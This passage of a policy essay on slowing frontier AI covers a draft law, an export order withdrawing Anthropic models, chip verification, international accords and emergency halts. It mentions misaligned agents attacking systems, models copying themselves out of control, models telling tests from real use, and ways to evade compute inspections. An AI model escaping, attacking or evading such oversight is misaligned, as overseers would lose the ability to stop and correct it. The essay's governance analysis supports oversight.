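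The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that, around then, AI systems will be completing research projects that take people months. At today's pace, software would improve 16-fold in those 18 months. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over a large share of the internet's computers. If he is even roughly right, this could happen before most of the law's measures begin.

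The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

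### Nineteen days in June

Yet the same government had already shown that a state can act quickly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Officials didn't need a new law or an international agreement, and because the company complied, they didn't have to enter a data centre.

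The order took the models away from customers, but that does not by itself stop a developer from using them for research or training the next ones. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a developer that carried on would have improved its software about 2.6-fold by the time the models returned.

The government also had no public rule for when to apply or lift such an order. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice, although the executive order of that month disclaimed any licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Without published criteria, developers can't prepare for an order and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies alike. The episode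 is good evidence that a government can act within days, but not that it would do so at the right time.

### What inspectors could see

An agreement to slow down would fail if its members could not check on one another. Chips are the best thing to check first, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs tens of thousands of them in the same place or closely connected.

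| What inspectors examine | What they can observe | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales and shipments | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Data centres | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, including by satellite | Which jobs run inside |
| Training runs | Chip activity, logs and saved copies of the model, if inspectors get access | Runs on undeclared chips, and false records |

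A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws roughly 140 megawatts with its cooling, about as much as a small city. Its operator would find it hard to hide the cluster but easy to hide what it is computing, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Automated research is even harder to detect than training, because much of it consists of running existing models, just as serving customers does.

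Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their ingredients have many ordinary uses, and that whoever secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead. It cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that verification of a complex technology is possible. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. But missiles are easier to verify, because they have one use and inspectors can watch a crew cut them up. Such regimes also took decades to build, as Anthropic says, and this one broke down in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

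Where chips keep reliable records of their work, inspectors would not have to examine them all. If a forbidden run uses a share f of the declared chips, checking n of them at random catches it with a probability of

1 − (1 − f)^n

A run that used 1% of a country's million declared chips would have a 95% chance of showing up in a random sample of 300. This calculation does not account for undeclared chips or forged records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends several independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Much of this equipment still needs to be built and tested against people trying to defeat it.

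Inspectors' work gets harder every month as better software reduces the number of chips needed to train a given model. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, about 16,000 would be enough a year from now at today's pace of improvement. At ten times that pace, 1,000 would be enough after three months, and a cluster that size fits in an ordinary warehouse. Verification would be easiest before an intelligence explosion begins and could become nearly impossible during one.

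### The governments' call and the Manchester Compact

The joint call that governments published in September 2026 sets no limit on the pace of AI development. It calls for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access, and for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Members of the United Nations would explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to the text published by the President of Finland.

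Convening states is a modest power, and even that would require a fast process to happen in time. The wording also leaves open whether "deployment" includes research inside a company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day after the first list appeared, and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

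All six belong to the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In a November 30 speech, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction.

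The G20 has the right members, but it works by consensus and its declarations don't bind anyone. The proposed compact contains no ceiling, speed limit or trigger for a pause. It could still help prepare for a pause, because countries that already share incident reports and accept independent checks would have less to negotiate if they later wanted to slow down together.

### Preparing for an emergency

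Governments also need plans in case every means of slowing AI fails or none exists. Chan and colleagues recommend keeping emergency plans for several scenarios of extreme AI progress, including sudden job losses, a confrontation between states and a loss of control over AI. They also want governments, developers and data-centre operators to prepare ways to pause particular AI research.

Halting particular work is better than cutting the power, because one data centre may be running a hospital's records, a bank's fraud checks and a hundred thousand AI researchers at once. To stop only the researchers, the operator has to know which jobs are theirs. It also needs an instruction from someone with the legal authority to give it, and staff who can carry it out at night. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they might lose only a few hours' work in a brief halt. That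 matters because officials will have poor evidence in an emergency, and they will act on it only if a false alarm does little harm.

A halt works only on machines that people still control. If a model has already copied itself to computers elsewhere, defenders have to find the copies before they can stop them. For this reason, Chan and colleagues suggest running some tests and research systems on networks with no outside connection, which would make theft and escape harder.

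Tabletop exercises can show where such plans fail. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise (2025), participants played senior US officials during a wave of cyberattacks that turned out to come from AI systems. They spent much of the discussion on who was responsible, because an attack by a foreign government calls for a different response from one by AI agents that nobody directs. This suggests that a plan should begin with steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating the affected machines, and that governments should be able to contact rivals quickly to rule out a deliberate attack.

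*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, drew on about 25 exercises in which players take the roles of governments, company leaders and AI systems. In the scenario, an oversight committee receives ambiguous evidence that its best model is misaligned. The committee votes 6 to 4 to continue in one ending and 6 to 4 to slow down in the other. The designers of such an exercise choose how fast AI improves, so the outcome is not evidence that real progress will be that fast. The exercises are more useful for finding missing phone numbers, unclear legal powers and decisions that nobody has assigned.

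### What a slowdown could cost

Companies' most common objection to pausing is that less careful rivals would catch up. How soon depends on the size of the lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. If only the leading companies stopped, and everyone else kept improving at the same rate, then after more than four months anyone could download models at least as capable as the leaders'. Open models may depend partly on copying the leaders, in which case they would slow down too. But in a close race, one company gains little time by pausing alone, which is why so many proposals depend on verification.

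Slowing AI development could also harm patients by delaying cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He still supports slowing down, because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend that time on alignment. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what that work produces. If companies only waited, patients would get cures later without anyone being safer.

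Governments and companies could both abuse powers to slow AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government hold back every company except one it favours. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A limit that stops everyone where they stand protects whoever is ahead. The limit may still be justified, but this is a strong reason for someone other than the leading companies to set it, with published criteria and a right of appeal.

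Progress could also jump when a pause ends. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple. If a one-year pause banned large training runs but let companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms, the first run afterwards could use nine times as much effective computing power as the last one before the pause. A jump that large would leave no room for survivable failures. A rule allowing only one doubling between safety assessments would split the jump into four steps, so a pause is safer if such a limit is already in place for when it ends.

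### The case for limits now

Some people want limits immediately, without waiting for a threshold. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. No leading developer paused. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about aligning dangerous models from the weak ones available, but he says this is not true of current models. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

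MIRI published the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty, in November 2025. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of common estimates for the number used to train GPT-4. It would also require states to track even small clusters of advanced chips. The treaty would restrict research into better algorithms too, because each improvement would let a smaller run produce the same ability.

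The best argument for acting early is that every other approach depends on a reliable signal of when to act. Tests are running out of hard questions, models may be able to distinguish tests from ordinary use, and a threshold for automated research may give only weeks of warning. But acting early would require agreement between the United States and China, and the loss of benefits would begin immediately. It would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can stop researchers from developing new ideas.

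Chip tracking is the part of MIRI's treaty that people could adopt without accepting the rest. A speed limit, a conditional pause and an emergency halt would all depend on knowing where the chips are, and a register takes years to complete. A register would also be less burdensome than any of those measures, and if AI progress stayed slow, its main downside would be some unnecessary paperwork.
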